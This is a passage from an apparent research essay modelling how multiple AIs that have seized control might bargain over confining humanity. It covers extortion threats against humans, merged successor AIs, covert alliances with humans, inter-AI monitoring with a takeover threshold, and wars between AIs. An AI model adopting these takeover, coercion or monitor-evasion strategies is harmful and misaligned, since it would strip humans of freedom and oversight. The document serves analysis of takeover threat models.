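| Members can pay each other | The average, 3 in 100 million | Light policing |

A vote would restrain the seven only if breaking the rule would hurt them, and they hold 70 percent of the power.

The rule matters more as the number of incumbents grows. If each of the ten independently had Greenblatt's 85 percent chance of being at least slightly motivated to keep humans alive, at least one would almost certainly be motivated, but the chance that all ten were would be only about 20 percent. AIs with similar training would probably be more alike than independent chances would make them, and fewer would care about human freedom than about human survival.

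Dividing the universe can also make an individual AI more tolerant. An AI that would give up a fixed number of galaxies for humans has less to lose to a rival when it owns only a tenth of everything, so it would accept a higher risk of one being built. But an AI that would give up a fixed fraction of what it owns is no more tolerant than before.

### What the three could offer the seven

The seven would save 14 galaxies between them by confining humans. The three would lose the equivalent of 294, after allowing for the two galaxies that each would save. Because the three would lose far more than the seven would gain, both groups could benefit from a deal. The three could give the seven slightly more than 14 galaxies in exchange for leaving people alone. Or they could supply the resources for the better policing, which takes only five galaxies' worth and would remove the seven's reason to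 confine anyone.

They could also offer insurance by promising to replace whatever a rival took. This would work against a rival that could seize only a few thousand galaxies. But a rival that destroyed everything would also destroy the insurers, so the three would have to provide compensation for that risk in advance.

If the AIs could easily arrange payments, the group would behave like a single incumbent whose weight was the average of its members' weights. If only three in ten cared about humans, each of those three would need a weight of about seven in a billion, instead of two in a billion, for people to stay free.

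One difficulty is that the three AIs might not agree on who should give up resources. Mohseni notes that care for humans is a public good among AIs, because whatever one of them gives also benefits every other AI that cares. If each of the three had a weight of only one in 100 million, and no better policing were available, each would give up at most eight galaxies to prevent confinement. Together they could cover the 14 galaxies needed, but none would give up that many alone, and each would prefer that the other two provide them.

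In Mohseni's model, if AIs grow in proportion to the resources they keep, humans end up no better off than before AI unless every AI with resources cares enough about them. This is a serious problem for AIs that make large, continuing gifts, but 14 galaxies are only about two billionths of what the three AIs own, so giving up that much once would hardly slow their growth.

Extortion could be worse. Greenblatt mentions that an AI might harm humans, or threaten to, to pressure someone who cares about them. The seven could demand far more than 14 galaxies if they knew the three would hand over as many as 294. Even an incumbent that didn't fear a human-built rival could threaten to confine people. The three might refuse to hand over more than the risk was worth, but that would only work if the seven believed them.

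The seven might also take the payment and confine people anyway. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, a forum post about artificial general intelligences, suggests that AIs could make a deal binding by building a successor whose values were a weighted sum of their own and giving it all their resources. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) also considers several AIs negotiating a shared utility function. If the ten incumbents' values were weighted equally, their successor would give humans a weight of three in 100 million, which in this example is enough for it to leave them unconfined.

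*Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) raises two doubts about such mergers. An explicit function may not fully describe an AI's values, and AIs may be unsure whether others are lying about the code they run. According to the post, AIs at roughly human level will probably be bad at this kind of cooperation. Incumbent AIs would be far more capable than that, but the AIs that might lie to them would be more capable too.

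If bargaining failed, the three could try to undo what the seven did, for example by supplying people with chips or freeing them from confinement. That prospect might persuade the seven to resume bargaining. *Exploring the stability of solar geoengineering agreements* (2022) gives an example in which hot countries want to cool the planet by two degrees and cold countries want to warm it by one. Acting separately, the hot countries cool it by 5/3 of a degree and the cold countries warm it by 4/3, for a net cooling of a third of a degree. Agreeing on that result from the start would take only a ninth of the effort.

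The incumbents could similarly agree on a moderate level of restriction instead of wasting resources opposing each other. But the three could not undo the killing of everyone on Earth, so they would have to prevent it, perhaps by keeping their own forces there before any dispute began.

### Humans as allies of one AI

If ten AIs held equal shares of power, one of them might want humans to build another AI that it expected to take its side. If the new AI received an equal share, the two allies would hold about 18 percent of everything, up from the 10 percent the first held alone. The first AI could design such an ally far better than humans could. But if the ten had agreed to build no more AIs and were checking each other's computers, a human project would hide the first AI's part in creating one.

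This would make humans a greater risk, because people with secret help from a superintelligence would have better designs, more chips and better hiding places than people working alone. The other incumbents would have a reason to restrict humans even if they thought humans couldn't build anything dangerous by themselves. They could instead punish any incumbent that helped a human project, but only if they could identify which one had helped.

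The seven would be especially suspicious of the three, who would gain from an eleventh AI that cared about humans. If the three offered to do all the policing, the seven might refuse and insist that all ten take part.

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that people probably couldn't benefit from divisions between AIs. In its analogy, a tribe offers to help one of two rival colonial powers against the other. The colonisers understand each other much better than the tribe understands either of them, and they meet far more often. Each uses the tribe's offer as a bargaining chip with the other, until they reach a deal that leaves the tribe out.

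A commenter replied that this was bad history, because colonial powers did fight each other and native peoples did take sides. The Cherokee fared much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock, which the commenter thought was probably due in large part to their choice of allies. The commenter also expected partially aligned AIs to form a coalition around their shared concern for humans, while selfish AIs would have no similar concern to unite them. In the ten-incumbent example, that coalition would be outnumbered, but three AIs that trusted each other might still hold out against seven that did not.

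Unlike native allies, however, humans under incumbent AIs might have nothing useful to offer. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that an AI too powerful to punish would still restrain itself if it had to compete with rivals for what people produced, because people would flee from an AI that took too much. Mohseni finds that such competition can raise humans' share only as far as the AIs depend on what humans supply. Incumbents with their own factories would hardly depend on humans. Help with building a new AI might be the only valuable thing people had left to sell, and selling it to one incumbent would give the other nine a reason to lock them up.

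### Inspections the AIs already need

If ten equally powerful AIs shared control, they would have to watch each other whatever humans did, because any one of them that secretly built a much stronger AI could take everything. Each would know the most efficient ways to train an AI, so inspectors would need to look for small hidden machines as well as data centres. They could search human workshops the same way with little extra effort. The idea came up under *But why would the AI kill us?* that AIs would police humans just as they policed the rest of their society. That is more plausible with ten AIs that distrust each other than with a single AI that has nobody else to watch.

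This would make tolerance easier to arrange. Suppose extending the inspections to Earth removed the risk from humans and took a hundredth of a galaxy instead of five galaxies. Any incumbent would then give up that much by itself, since doing so would save it two galaxies. The seven might still prefer confinement because it takes only a five-hundredth of a galaxy, but the three would only have to make up the difference.

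People would still lose much of their privacy, and the same network could enforce harsher limits later. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) proposes that AIs and humans form a collective, called a Leviathan, to police selfish AIs. It warns that the collective would be useless against an AI stronger than all the others combined, and that helping AIs to cooperate could end in catastrophe. After a takeover, humans would have no real say in such a collective, so only the AIs' values would limit what it did to humans.

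Mohseni's model shows when monitoring could keep caring AIs from losing ground to selfish ones. Suppose a caring AI leaves humans a share x of its resources. Monitors catch a selfish AI with probability q and take away a fraction σ of what it has. Selfish AIs spread if σq is less than x. If the monitors come from the same population, detection gets worse as selfish AIs multiply, and they take over once their share of the population passes

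1 − x/(σq₀)

where q₀ is the chance of detection when all the monitors are reliable. If x is a thousandth, σ is a tenth and q₀ is a half, the tipping point is 98 percent. Seven selfish incumbents out of ten would be well below it. But the formula assumes that honest monitors can punish whomever they catch, and three AIs could find it very hard to fine seven.

### Wars and races between AIs

All these arrangements require the AIs in power to be at peace with each other. Small advantages matter much more in a war, so Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover.

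The same reasoning implies much less tolerance for human AI research during a war. Suppose two equal incumbents are fighting over everything, and humans have a one-in-a-thousand chance of finishing an AI in time to shift the odds by ten percentage points. The expected shift is one part in 10,000, which is 100,000 times the one-in-a-billion risk in the peaceful example. That AI could be far weaker than either incumbent and still matter this much. Each incumbent would have reason to stop projects that might help its enemy and protect those that might help it, so some people could briefly have more freedom to build AI, as long as they built what their protector wanted. If Soares is right that one AI would win quickly, such a war would be short or would never start.

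Greenblatt worries that AIs in an uncoordinated industrial race could not spare people without falling behind. This worry applies less to tolerating human AI research, which would not slow an incumbent's factories the way keeping Earth habitable might. The incumbent would mainly have to accept some risk and provide some guards. An industrial race could therefore kill most of humanity and still give the AIs little additional reason to restrict the survivors' research.

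The failure to coordinate would matter much more. Greenblatt notes that if only some AIs wanted a fast industrial expansion, it would still happen unless the others coordinated or fought to stop it. He also thinks that the more rogue AIs there are, the more likely it is that one would benefit from mass deaths. Coercion could follow the same pattern, since a single incumbent could confine humanity. AIs that could not agree to slow their factories would probably also fail to agree on payments or joint policing, and the least tolerant AI would then decide what humans were allowed to build.
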